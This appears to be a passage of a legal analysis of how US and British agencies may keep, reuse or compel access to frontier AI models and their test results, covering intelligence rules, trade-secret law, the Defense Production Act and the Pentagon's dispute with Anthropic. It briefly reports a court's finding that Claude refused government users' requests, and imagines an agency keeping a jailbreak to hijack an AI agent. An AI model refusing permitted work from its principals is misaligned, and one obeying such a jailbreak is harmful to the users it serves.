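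Collecting the material, keeping it, using it for another purpose and passing it on are separate acts, and an agency may be free to do some but not others. In the United States and Britain, the general law mostly restricts passing a company's secrets to outsiders and puts few limits on reuse inside the agency. The third premise is therefore largely true unless the developer negotiates better terms before the test.

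### Executive Order 12333 and the NSA's procedures

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, lets American intelligence agencies collect, keep or pass on information about "United States persons" only under procedures that the attorney general has approved. A company incorporated in the United States counts as a US person unless a foreign government directs and controls it, so OpenAI and Anthropic both qualify.

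The NSA's *Procedures Governing the Conduct of DoD Intelligence Activities* (2022) is the agency's version of a Defense Department manual that puts the order into practice. Under the manual, a developer's subsidiary incorporated abroad is not a US person, even if an American company owns all of it. The NSA has "collected" information as soon as it receives it, even if a company volunteered it. To collect information about a US person deliberately, the agency must reasonably believe that it needs the information for an authorised intelligence mission. The information must also fit one of thirteen categories, one of which is information collected with the person's consent.

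The NSA can keep volunteered information about a US person for up to five years while staff evaluate it, and the director can add another five. After that the NSA must delete it, unless it qualifies for permanent retention. Information that the company agreed to hand over qualifies if the agency reasonably believes it is needed for an authorised mission, even if the agency first collected it for a different one. The manual restricts access to cleared staff whose work requires the information, but has no general rule limiting later use to the original purpose.

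When testing is voluntary, the real limit on what the agency may keep and reuse therefore comes from the agreement. Without the developer's consent, the NSA would have to fit the information into another category, such as foreign intelligence, and details of an American company's unreleased model would rarely fit. Consent removes that obstacle. The manual defines consent as permission to take "particular actions", so the agreement's wording matters a great deal. If a developer agrees to a test of hacking ability and requires the agency to delete the answers after 90 days, the agency's lawyers have a definite limit to apply, but they have almost none if it agrees to "access for national security purposes".

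The manual may not cover the material that matters most to a developer. It protects information that is reasonably likely to identify a US person, but excludes references to a product by its brand or its maker's name, such as "Ford Mustang". It therefore probably wouldn't cover a record that Claude failed a certain test, or a prompt that defeats Claude's safeguards. The manual also doesn't apply to the NSA director's work as National Manager for classified networks, so other Defense Department policies would govern a test the agency ran for that purpose.

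A developer can't enforce these rules in court, because the order and the manual both state that they create no enforceable rights. Agency heads must report to the Intelligence Oversight Board, which advises the president, activities that may violate the law or an executive order. The developer can complain to the NSA's inspector general or to Congress, but can't make either act.

A developer may not know that an agency is involved in a test. Executive Order 12333 lets intelligence agencies contract with private companies without revealing their role, so a developer that lends its model to a private testing firm would be wise to ask who the client is.

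### The Trade Secrets Act and public-records law

The U.S. *Trade Secrets Act* makes it a crime for a federal official to publish or disclose a company's trade secrets "in any manner or to any extent not authorized by law". An official who does so faces a fine or up to a year in prison and must lose their job.

The act doesn't punish agency employees for using what they learn during a test. An NSA engineer who learned how a developer trains its model could use the method on one of the agency's own models without violating the act, although telling a friend at a rival company about it would be a crime.

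Passing the method to another agency is a disclosure, but the Justice Department has tended to find such disclosures lawful. Its 1985 opinion *Inter-Departmental Disclosure of Information Submitted Under the Shipping Act of 1984* relied on a "general presumption" that federal agencies may share information freely with each other. Its 1999 opinion *Applicability of Trade Secrets Act to Intra-Governmental Exchange of Regulatory Information* allowed a housing-finance regulator to give companies' confidential information to certain other financial regulators.

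An opinion from 1981 is closer to model testing because it concerned the Commerce Department, which now houses CAISI. The Justice Department's *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* concluded that Commerce could give intelligence agencies some of its confidential export information without any special finding. It could share the rest only if the commerce secretary first found that withholding it would be contrary to the national interest. The president could direct the secretary to make that finding, according to a summary from the Knight First Amendment Institute. Congress has since replaced the export law, so the opinion doesn't settle what CAISI may share. But a developer would be unwise to assume that the Commerce Department's promise of confidentiality prevents it from sharing the developer's secrets with other agencies.

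Prosecutors must also prove that the official knew the disclosure was forbidden, according to *Protection Of Government Property*, part of an archived Department of Justice manual for prosecutors. An official who follows the agency's own sharing policy faces little risk of prosecution. The company can't bring the prosecution itself. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the act doesn't let companies sue directly either, though they can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release their information.

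The Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to government records, exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency obtained from outside. Agencies may usually choose to release exempt records, but the Trade Secrets Act separately forbids them to release trade secrets, as the Department of Justice's *Discretionary Disclosure and Exemption 4* (1985) explains. A rival therefore can't get a developer's secrets by requesting them, but the exemption gives the developer no control over what the agency does with them.

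### Cooperative research agreements

A federal laboratory can offer stronger protection by signing a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, with a company. The laboratory may not disclose trade secrets or confidential business information it gets from the company. The statute, published by GovInfo, lets agencies authorise their laboratory directors to make these agreements.

The statute has a different rule for information that the joint research produces. The laboratory may protect it from release for up to five years, or up to thirty for certain nuclear information, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §3710a*. A developer would supply its design documents as the partner, so the ban on disclosure would apply to them. Test scores and newly discovered jailbreaks would probably count as products of the research, for which protection is optional and temporary. Both protections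 cover only disclosure, so the partner has to negotiate any limit on the laboratory's own use.

The government normally also gets a free, permanent licence to use inventions that the partner's employees make under the agreement. The licence wouldn't cover a model the developer had already built, but it might cover a new safeguard its staff invented during the joint work.

The main advantage of a CRADA is that a company may be able to sue for damages if the government breaks it. In 2008 the Court of Federal Claims found that the US Air Force had breached a CRADA by disclosing the proprietary information of its partner, Spectrum Sciences, a small company that worked on equipment for assembling munitions. A developer suing the NSA would find it harder to prove a breach, because the misuse would probably be classified. The government could also invoke the state secrets privilege, which sometimes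 ends a case before the court decides who was right.

The public does not know whether CAISI's agreements with developers are CRADAs or what they allow the government to keep. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing.

### The protective clause in Executive Order 14409

Under Executive Order 14409's voluntary scheme, the government's early access to models must come with "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements", according to the text in the Federal Register.

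For a developer worried about reuse, the most important word in this clause is "use", because none of the others clearly covers what the agency does with material it already has. But the grammar is unclear, and the clause might call for limits only on the use of intellectual property. The law firm Latham & Watkins reads it more broadly in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, applying the requirements on protection, use and nondisclosure to confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk as well. That reading would give developers a better argument for limits on what the government does with jailbreaks and test results, which may not be anyone's intellectual property.

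The clause doesn't mention deletion, and it doesn't specify who decides what is "appropriate" or whom the requirements bind. Some of the nondisclosure terms may well bind the developer, because the NSA has its own secrets to protect, such as the tasks in its benchmark.

The clause also applies only to the access of up to 30 days before release to trusted partners. It does not cover the earlier step, in which a developer asks whether a model still under development is good enough at hacking to count as a covered frontier model. The NSA presumably has to test the model to answer that question. The part of the order on classified benchmarking also lacks the clause. It lets agencies share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", without restricting this to the developer of the model in question. The unpublished framework may fill these gaps.

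Soon after the order came out, lawyers noticed that it postponed the hard decisions. Ropes & Gray advised developers to look closely at the terms because the details "remain to be negotiated". Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* noted that safeguards for model weights and trade secrets were still to be settled.

The protective clause is weaker still because, under Section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the United States, its agencies or its staff. A developer therefore can't sue under the order if the NSA's protections are not "appropriate" or if the agency ignores them. Section 5(a) also leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact.

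The disclaimer covers only rights created by the order, so a developer could still get enforceable rights from a separate contract. But the developer gains very little if the document it signs contains only a promise to follow the framework and a repeated statement that the framework creates no rights.

### Section 19 and GCHQ's two functions

British law is more explicit about reuse. Section 19(2) of the *Counter-Terrorism Act 2008* lets GCHQ, MI5 and MI6 use information obtained for one of their functions in any of their others. One of GCHQ's two functions is to gather intelligence from communications and equipment, which can include breaking into computers. The other is to give advice on protecting information. If staff at GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre learn something from an AI developer while helping to defend British networks, section 19(2) allows the intelligence side of GCHQ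 to use it.

Civilian bodies such as AISI can also easily pass information to GCHQ, because section 19 overrides a duty of confidence and any other restriction on disclosure, "however imposed". HMRC's *Information disclosure Gateways with other government departments* requires only "a basic explanation" of why an intelligence service needs the information. HMRC, the tax authority, usually guards taxpayers' records strictly, so an official at AISI would probably not need a fuller explanation to hand over test results.

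There are good reasons for such a broad rule. The *Counter-Terrorism Act 2008*'s explanatory notes describe how the rule replaced several narrower provisions in other laws. Officials who must find the right provision before sharing a warning may share it too late. If AISI found that a model could break into hospital computers, most people would want GCHQ's defenders to know the same day. But section 19(2) also lets GCHQ use the information to break into foreign hospitals' computers, provided that this serves one of its lawful purposes.

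A gap in the wording could help a developer object to reuse. The rule that overrides confidentiality refers to "a disclosure", while the rule on reuse doesn't mention confidentiality. In English law, a duty of confidence can forbid using information as well as disclosing it. A developer could therefore argue that AISI was free to give GCHQ the test results, but that GCHQ could use them only for the purpose for which the developer had provided them. GCHQ would reply that Parliament expressly allowed it to use information across its functions. GCHQ's argument seems stronger, but there doesn't appear to be a published ruling.

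### The 1994 act and the oversight bodies

Under the Intelligence Services Act 1994, GCHQ may gather intelligence only for national security, for Britain's economic well-being in relation to people abroad, or to help prevent or detect serious crime. A summary in the GUARDINT collection of documents on intelligence oversight lists these purposes. The Act also gives GCHQ's director duties that another legal summary in the collection calls "specific statutory limits". The director must make sure that GCHQ obtains information only as far as necessary for its functions, and discloses it only as far as necessary for those functions or for criminal proceedings.

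The 2008 act leaves these duties in force. It also doesn't permit disclosures that data protection law or certain parts of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 prohibit. But data protection law covers personal information, and a model's answers to invented test questions contain little of it. The limits in the 1994 act would stop GCHQ from giving a developer's secrets to a British competitor as a favour. They probably wouldn't stop it from using those secrets to improve its own hacking tools, because hacking for national security is part of its job.

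Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee examines the policies, spending and operations of the intelligence services, including GCHQ. The investigatory powers commissioner, a senior judge, oversees their use of powers such as interception and hacking. Neither routinely inspects AISI's tests, and a test that a developer has agreed to needs no warrant.

The Investigatory Powers Tribunal is more useful to a developer because it hears complaints about the intelligence services from companies as well as individuals. In 2014 seven internet providers complained to it about GCHQ's hacking, though they lost. The tribunal can examine secret evidence and, if a complaint succeeds, award compensation or order the service to destroy records. But a developer that loses usually learns only that the tribunal made no decision in its favour, and may never find out whether GCHQ kept anything. American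 developers have no equivalent tribunal for complaints about the NSA.

### A jailbreak kept for operations

Suppose an NSA tester discovers a jailbreak, a short instruction that makes an AI agent obey whoever wrote it, and the agency wants to use it against a foreign ministry that relies on the same model. The jailbreak probably doesn't identify a US person, so the NSA's manual sets no deadline for deleting it. Keeping it is not a disclosure under the Trade Secrets Act. The government's process for reviewing software flaws may not cover jailbreaks either, so the developer may have to rely on whatever its agreement with the agency requires.

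The operation would still need legal authority. The main American law against hacking exempts lawfully authorised intelligence work, but surveillance law may apply if the agency intercepts the ministry's messages on the developer's American servers. These rules control whom the NSA may spy on, but they don't require it to tell the developer how it got in or to stop using a method because it came from a test.

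In Britain, AISI's testers might find the jailbreak and give it to the National Cyber Security Centre, which could use it to warn British organisations. Section 19(2) would then let GCHQ's intelligence staff use it against the ministry. GCHQ would normally need a warrant to interfere with the ministry's computers, and a judicial commissioner would have to approve the warrant after considering whether the hacking is necessary and proportionate. This limits the operation but does little to protect the developer, because the hacking could be justified even though the developer had never agreed to this use of the test.

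### Transcripts used to train an agency's model

An agency that ran a month of testing could store the 13 billion tokens of answers in about 50 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. If the NSA used the answers to train its own model, the Trade Secrets Act would not apply while the material stayed inside the agency. Some transcripts might name real Americans, and the rules in the NSA's manual would apply to those parts, but staff could remove the names and train on everything else.

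The order's protective clause matters most here, because training another model uses the developer's material without revealing anything to outsiders. A sensible agreement would forbid such training outright. Developers usually ban customers from training competing models on their outputs, but a special agreement for testers may replace the ordinary terms of service and could accidentally omit the ban. The developer would also need some way to discover a breach, and it would have very little evidence of one if the agency kept the new model secret and never let it leave its network.

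GCHQ would have an even stronger legal basis. If it had received the transcripts to assess threats to British networks, section 19(2) would let it reuse them to train a model for sorting intercepted messages. AISI could not rely on this provision because it isn't an intelligence service. Its agreement with the developer and the ordinary law on confidential information would still apply if it wanted to train a model for its own use.

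### A capability estimate passed to procurement staff

Of these materials, testers are most likely to share estimates of what a model can do, because sharing them can seem harmless and even responsible. Suppose the NSA finds that one unreleased model solves 70 percent of its hacking tasks and another solves 40 percent. Taxpayers would benefit if the staff who buy AI for the agency knew this. The NSA's manual counts information as shared only when it leaves the agency, so the testers could tell the purchasing staff without meeting the manual's conditions for sharing. Those conditions probably wouldn't apply if the testers told the army either, because the estimate names a product and not a person.

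The Trade Secrets Act could apply if the estimate revealed something confidential about how the model works, but the Justice Department's broad view of sharing between agencies makes a prosecution unlikely. The developer's main risk is commercial. Purchasing staff may pay more if they know that only its model can do a job, but they may also use the model's weaknesses to bargain down the price, or tell a rival bidder about the unreleased model. An agreement could prevent most of this harm by letting purchasing staff see results only after the model's public release, and the government could still use those results when deciding what to buy.

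Under British law, section 19 overrides confidentiality when AISI gives an estimate to GCHQ, but not when it gives the same estimate to the Ministry of Defence's purchasing staff. GCHQ may then pass the estimate to the ministry if this is necessary for GCHQ's own functions, which include advising on the security of information. Advice that a model is too easy to hijack would fit those functions well, unlike advice that it is good value for money. An AISI official who wanted to warn defence buyers about an insecure model might therefore find it legally safer to go through GCHQ than to tell the ministry directly.

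## Powers to compel access to a model

An agency obtains whatever it keeps after a test because the developer agreed to the test. The fourth premise of the fear about testing is that the state can override a developer who refuses. The state might take the model outright, which raises questions of property and compensation, or order the developer to give access.

The United States has one law that might support an order compelling access to a model, the Defense Production Act. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic, then punished the company in other ways when Anthropic refused. British ministers can give secret notices to communications companies, and may be able to give them to AI developers too.

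### The Defense Production Act in 2026

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, early in the Korean War, so that the president could direct industry towards military needs. Presidents have since used it much more widely, including to respond to the Covid-19 pandemic, a baby formula shortage and an energy crisis in California, according to the AP.

The Defense Production Act now has three parts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Title I lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them first. Title III lets the president offer loans, purchases and subsidies, which a company can decline. Title VII contains general provisions, including a power to demand information. Another title of the original act let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed it to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers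 for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

Most of the act expires unless Congress keeps renewing it, and it lapsed for several weeks in the autumn of 2025. A defence law that December extended it to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap spending law, which Trump signed on 2 September (Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*), then moved the date to 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, GovInfo). The act's powers over companies therefore remain in force unchanged until 11 December, unless Congress acts again.

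A lapse would not free every company from priority orders. During the 2025 gap, the law firm Haynes Boone explained that agencies could not sign new priority contracts but could arguably keep placing priority orders under some existing ones.

Trump has used the Defense Production Act several times in 2026, mostly to bring companies together or pay them. In June he invoked it for voluntary agreements on weapons production (CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*), and in October for financial incentives to the oil industry (Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*). There is no public record of a compulsory order to an AI developer.

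A bill in the House of Representatives would renew the act until 2031 and narrow Title I, which the president could then use only to address a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. The national emergency condition is weaker than it sounds, because presidents declare those emergencies themselves. The bill would also stop the president from controlling the civilian distribution of a material for more than a year, with one possible extension of 180 days (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). A committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

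### Priority orders

A priority order is a purchase that the seller can't ordinarily refuse. The agency marks its contract with a rating, and the company must fill that order before its unrated ones. A company that wilfully disobeys commits a crime, though the maximum penalty is only a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The act also protects a company that obeys from lawsuits by customers whose orders are delayed.

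These orders cover services as well as goods, so they are well suited to a developer's existing service. If the NSA wanted 5,000 tokens a second from a model that OpenAI already sells, a priority order could put the agency ahead of commercial customers when computing power was short. But the agency would get only the service those customers get, with all the same safeguards.

The government's power to order a version without safeguards is much less clear. The Commerce Department's rules let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, and a developer could cite this if an agency ordered a model that never refuses. A company can also reject an order from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale, which a developer could cite if an agency wanted the ordinary model without a ban on mass surveillance.

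The Commerce Department can direct a company to accept an order anyway. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told the AP that the government might try to overrule a company's objections, and that the two sides would probably end up in court. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, said no government had ever used the act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe or to dictate its terms of service.

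Testing could weaken the developer's position here. Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, so a government lawyer could argue that they do supply such models. The developer would reply that lending a model for a test isn't the same as selling it. The developer's argument seems stronger, but no court appears to have ruled on it.

An order for the weights would be harder still to justify, because developers of closed models don't sell them. The Commerce rules have another exception for things that a company makes only for its own use and has supplied to nobody in the past two years. Most closed weights fit this description well, but they fit it less well once a developer has put a copy on a classified government network, even if only to run an agreed service.

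The closest American precedent for ordering a company to remove a product's protections is a 2016 case under the All Writs Act of 1789. A federal magistrate ordered Apple to write iPhone software without the limits on guessing a passcode, so that the FBI could open a dead attacker's phone. Apple argued, among other things, that code is speech and the government can't compel it. A developer told to retrain its model would presumably make the same argument. No higher court decided the question, because the FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case.

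### Allocation and information demands

Title I also lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence. Under the Commerce rules, the government can order a company to reserve some capacity, to take or stop a particular action, or to use no more than a set amount of a material, service or facility. In April 2020 the government used this power to keep scarce masks and gloves in the country.

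In AI, the natural target would be computing power. The president could order a data centre to set aside ten thousand chips for the military, which would help an agency that had a copy of a model but too few computers to run it.

Allocation is poorly suited to the model itself, because a developer can copy the weights as often as it likes, while the supply of chips is limited. Before using Title I to control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce and critical, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without serious disruption to that market. The Congressional Research Service describes these findings as a condition of any use of Title I, but the statute requires them only for controlling civilian distribution. An order that gave the military access without affecting other customers' access might therefore not need them.

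An order to hand over the weights would face another objection, because it would look much more like requisition than allocation. In 1950 Congress gave the president a separate power for each, and it later let the power to requisition expire but not the power to allocate. That is a good reason to think the power to allocate doesn't include requisition.

The power to demand information is the only part of the act that a president has publicly used on frontier models. Section 705 lets him require reports and records, take sworn testimony, and inspect a company's premises and property to help him administer or enforce the act. In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden invoked the act to make developers of very large models report their safety test results, their security measures and who held the weights. Trump revoked the order when he returned to office.

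Biden's executive order required companies to report the results of their own tests. It did not require them to give the government a model to test, with or without safeguards. A president could go further by citing the power to inspect "property" under the Defense Production Act and demanding to examine the weights on the developer's premises. But the inspection would have to serve the act's purposes, such as finding out whether industry can meet defence needs. Using the model for a month to search foreign networks for flaws would go well beyond such an inspection.

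### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Anthropic objected to two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said it had no interest in using AI for either, so the dispute was largely about who should decide which uses were allowed. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the department would not let any company dictate how it made operational decisions.

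In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until Friday the 27th to allow unrestricted military use of Claude or lose its contract. Defense officials also warned that they might designate the company a supply-chain risk, or invoke the Defense Production Act to use its products without its approval. The AP noted that these two threats were hard to reconcile, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that the military couldn't do without it. On Thursday the 26th, Parnell mentioned only the contract and the designation, so the Pentagon seemed to be backing away from invoking the act.

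Anthropic refused. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and in March the government designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. The government carried out its threats to stop doing business with Anthropic, but there is no sign that it invoked the Defense Production Act against the company.

The Pentagon needed the act less than its threats implied. Every leading AI company except Anthropic was already supplying a new internal military network, so the military could get similar models from them. An order under the act would also have tested a doubtful legal theory in court, and a defeat would have weakened the threat against every other developer.

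### The two designations in court

Besides affecting the government's own purchases, the designations let it stop contractors from using Anthropic's products in government work, as *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains. Contractors may have to find out where they use Claude, report it, and remove it if the Pentagon tells them to. Depending on the case, this may extend to a contractor's ordinary office work.

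One designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk relied on section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which deals with military purchasing. On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the statute did not allow the designation. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that she called the designation "unlawful retaliation". A permanent injunction now blocks it, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

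The other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is still in force. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Claude had refused requests from government users. There had also been a dispute about whether Anthropic's contract allowed Claude to be used in an overseas military operation. Katsas reasoned that because the company could enforce its contract terms through training, the Pentagon could fairly worry that a defence system might "fail to engage".

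The majority held that the 2018 law doesn't require the government to show malice. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because the contract talks failed, not because of the company's public views. This is hard to reconcile with Judge Lin's finding. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that Congress had wanted to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that the ruling would leave a contractor to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

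Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote in mid-November that such requests rarely succeed, but thought the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling improved this one's chances.

The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon stop using Claude, but gives it no right to use Claude on the Pentagon's own terms. Still, the court's reasoning could increase demand for model weights. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov, the government version of Claude, after deployment, but the court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. An official who shares that worry would want a copy on government machines that the developer can't update without permission, and preferably one the government could retrain. Trump's June memorandum on national security uses of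 AI already pushes agencies in that direction.

The government's measures against Anthropic also hurt its own agencies. On 23 June, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) linked the NSA's loss of the model to the designation. The export controls explain the loss more directly, but only parts of the agency lost access, so other parts may have had the model by another route.

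### The ban on foreign nationals

The June export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were separate from the Defense Production Act. Export controls restrict sending goods, software and technical knowledge abroad, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes most of the controls on civilian technology. Under Commerce Department rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. This rule explains how the June controls could apply to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

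The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without publishing a rule first. It did this to Nvidia in 2022, for advanced chips going to China. The June directive was probably the same kind of order.

If so, its legal basis was open to challenge. The Commerce Department has long advised that letting a foreigner use software on an American company's servers does not count as exporting the software. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer, not the model's weights. The government could reply that some answers are themselves controlled technology, such as detailed instructions for an attack. But that argument better supports blocking those answers than barring every foreigner from the model.

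However, a company in Anthropic's position has little reason to sue. The 2018 act exempts most export-control decisions from the usual court review of agency decisions, and Anthropic would have gone without sales throughout any litigation. It complied and switched both models off.

When the controls ended on 30 June, Anthropic promised the government wider early access, which the directive had not demanded. The government got this promise within the month without using any power to compel access. A contested order under the Defense Production Act would probably have taken much longer.

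In October Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, vowed in an interview to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that don't cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Michael can't impose export controls alone, because the Commerce Department issues them. But he is one of the leaders of Trump's Super Intelligence Force, and after June developers had reason to take the threat seriously.

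In the United States, the fourth premise is therefore doubtful if it means that an official can lawfully order a developer to hand over its weights or a version of its model without safeguards. It is much stronger if it means that the government can put pressure on a developer, because the government can cut the developer off from federal work and, at least for a few weeks, from most of its customers. As far as is publicly known, Anthropic has still kept both of its bans, so a rich company can refuse if it is willing to lose business. A company that depended on defence contracts might not hold out as long.

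### British notices and the Apple case

AISI can't compel a developer to share a model, so a British minister who wanted to override a refusal would need another power. The most likely source is the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which governs interception and hacking by the state and lets ministers give two kinds of notice to telecommunications operators.

A technical capability notice requires an operator to maintain the ability to help with surveillance, for example by intercepting a suspect's messages or removing encryption that the operator applied. The authorities still need a warrant or other authorisation to use that ability. A national security notice requires an operator in the United Kingdom to take whatever steps the minister considers necessary for national security. In both cases the minister must consider the demand proportionate, and a judicial commissioner must approve it.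 The operator may not reveal the notice without permission.

An AI developer with British users probably counts as a telecommunications operator under the Investigatory Powers Act. The act's definition includes services that help people create, manage or store communications sent over a network, and a communication can pass between a person and a machine. A chatbot that answers questions over the internet and saves the conversations seems to fit. The developer could argue that it sells answers and merely uses the network to deliver them, but webmail and cloud storage providers could argue something similar, and the government applies the definition to them.

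The best-known technical capability notice went to Apple. In January 2025, according to press reports, the Home Office ordered the company to provide access to files that customers had stored online with end-to-end encryption, for which Apple had no key. Apple stopped offering this encryption to new users in Britain and challenged the notice at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. In August, after protests from Washington, the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had dropped the demand. In October the press reported a new notice, limited to British users' data.

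The Home Office wanted access to Apple customers' files and did not ask for the source code of Apple's products. A similar notice to an AI developer would concern its users' conversations, especially if the developer had encrypted them so that even it couldn't read them. The notice wouldn't give the state the model's weights, and it probably couldn't require a version without safeguards, because a model's refusals don't protect anyone's messages from interception.

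AI agents complicate this. Suppose a suspect uses an agent that reads email and runs programs on the suspect's computer. Officers with a hacking warrant might want the developer to make the agent copy files, and a technical capability notice can require an operator to be ready to help with such warrants. The developer would have good reason to resist turning its product against a user, but even if it lost, it would keep control of the model.

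A national security notice could bring the government closer to having access to the model itself, because it can require an operator to provide "services or facilities" that help an intelligence service work more securely or more effectively. Read literally, that could include giving GCHQ's analysts hosted access to a model, perhaps even a version without safeguards if the developer already had one. Ministers may not use a notice mainly to do something that needs a warrant, but asking a model to summarise documents that GCHQ already holds would not normally need a warrant.

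A developer could contest the notice on several grounds. Parliament wrote the power with communications networks in mind, and a judicial commissioner might not accept that forcing a company to supply its most valuable product is proportionate. The developer could also ask the minister to review the notice. Obtaining the weights would be even harder, because the notice applies only to operators in the United Kingdom, and American companies can keep the weights with the parent company abroad. Handing them to GCHQ might also require an American export licence.

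Nobody outside the government and the companies can tell whether a minister has given an AI developer either kind of notice. The Apple notice became public only because someone leaked it. Britain's bargaining position is also weak, because an AI developer could withdraw a whole model from British customers, as Apple did with a feature.

### Users' data and the model

States have much clearer powers over what people type into a service than over the service itself. American investigators with a warrant can make a developer hand over a suspect's conversations with its chatbot, much as they can with email, but this gives them no new access to the model.

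An agency that obtained a model's weights would not also get users' chat histories. The developer stores conversations separately, and the weights contain at most traces of those used in training. The agency would still need the developer's records to find out what a particular person had asked.

Orders for users' data also produce too little text to be very useful for distillation. If a heavy user exchanges 5 million tokens with a chatbot in a year, an agency would need a year's records from 2,600 such people to match the 13 billion tokens it could collect in a month of hosted access. Technology companies often publish how many demands for users' data they receive from governments, but those figures are almost no help in determining whether a government has demanded a model.

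## Seizure, compensation and state ownership

The June export controls and the Pentagon's threats put pressure on Anthropic, but Anthropic kept its weights. A government that wanted the model itself would have to seize the weights or take over the developer. In the United States, the legality of doing so depends mainly on whether Congress has authorised the seizure. If it has, the owner can usually get compensation but can't get the property back.

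### Truman and the steel mills

In April 1952, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a national strike. A few hours before it was due to start, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies sued, and the resulting U.S. Supreme Court decision, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), is still the leading case on presidential seizures.

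The court held that a president's power to seize property must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither gave Truman that power. His position as commander in chief was not enough, because taking property to keep factories open was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities". Congress could have authorised the seizure. Two existing laws let the president take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them, and called the procedure in one of them "much too cumbersome" for the crisis.

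A president who sent officials to copy a developer's weights without a statute would therefore probably lose in court, but a ruling for the developer might come too late. In the steel case, a trial judge blocked the seizure after three weeks, an appeals court suspended that ruling the same day, and the government kept the mills until the Supreme Court ruled, 55 days after Truman's order. The government could then give the mills back. If it held a developer's servers for that long, it could copy the weights on the first day, and no judge could be sure that it had returned or deleted every copy.

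### The seizure laws that remain

The cumbersome procedure belonged to the Defense Production Act's requisition title, which expired in 1953. That title covered materials, property and facilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Production Act*. Notes to the text of U.S. Congress' *The Defense Production Act* (1950) record the repeal of the whole title, which came in 2009. A president could argue that Congress stopped granting the power but never forbade its use. However, Justice Robert Jackson wrote in the steel case that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress, and a court could well read the repeal as a sign of that will.

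The other law that Truman declined to use is still in force. It lets the president order articles or materials for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons programme. If the company refuses, he may take "immediate possession" of its plant, mine or other facility and run it to produce what he ordered. The government must pay fair compensation as rent (GovInfo). For orders above $25 million, the president must first notify Congress and wait 60 days, not counting Congress's longer recesses (PolicyRisk). Another law covers plants that make weapons or "necessary supplies for the armed forces", but only when the country is at war or war is imminent (CustomsMobile).

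Congress wrote these laws for factories, and they fit AI badly. A data centre is clearly a facility, but a model may not be an article or a material. In 2015 a federal appeals court decided that "articles" in a trade law meant physical things, not digital files, and a developer would surely cite that decision. The peacetime law covers only the facilities of the company that refused the order, while developers rent much of their computing power from other companies. It also lets the government run a plant, which is different from taking a copy of a model stored there.

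The second half of the fourth premise is that the state can take a model from a developer who refuses. Congress can therefore do this, but a president acting alone in peacetime probably lacks the legal power to. A president willing to lose in court could still end up with the weights.

### Payment for temporary control

The Fifth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it lawfully takes private property for public use. In May 1943 the government took over most of the country's coal mines to prevent a strike, and it kept one belonging to the Pewee Coal Company until October. The mines' managers stayed, but they had to act as the government's agents, fly the American flag and put up signs reading "United States Property!" In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that this temporary control was a taking.

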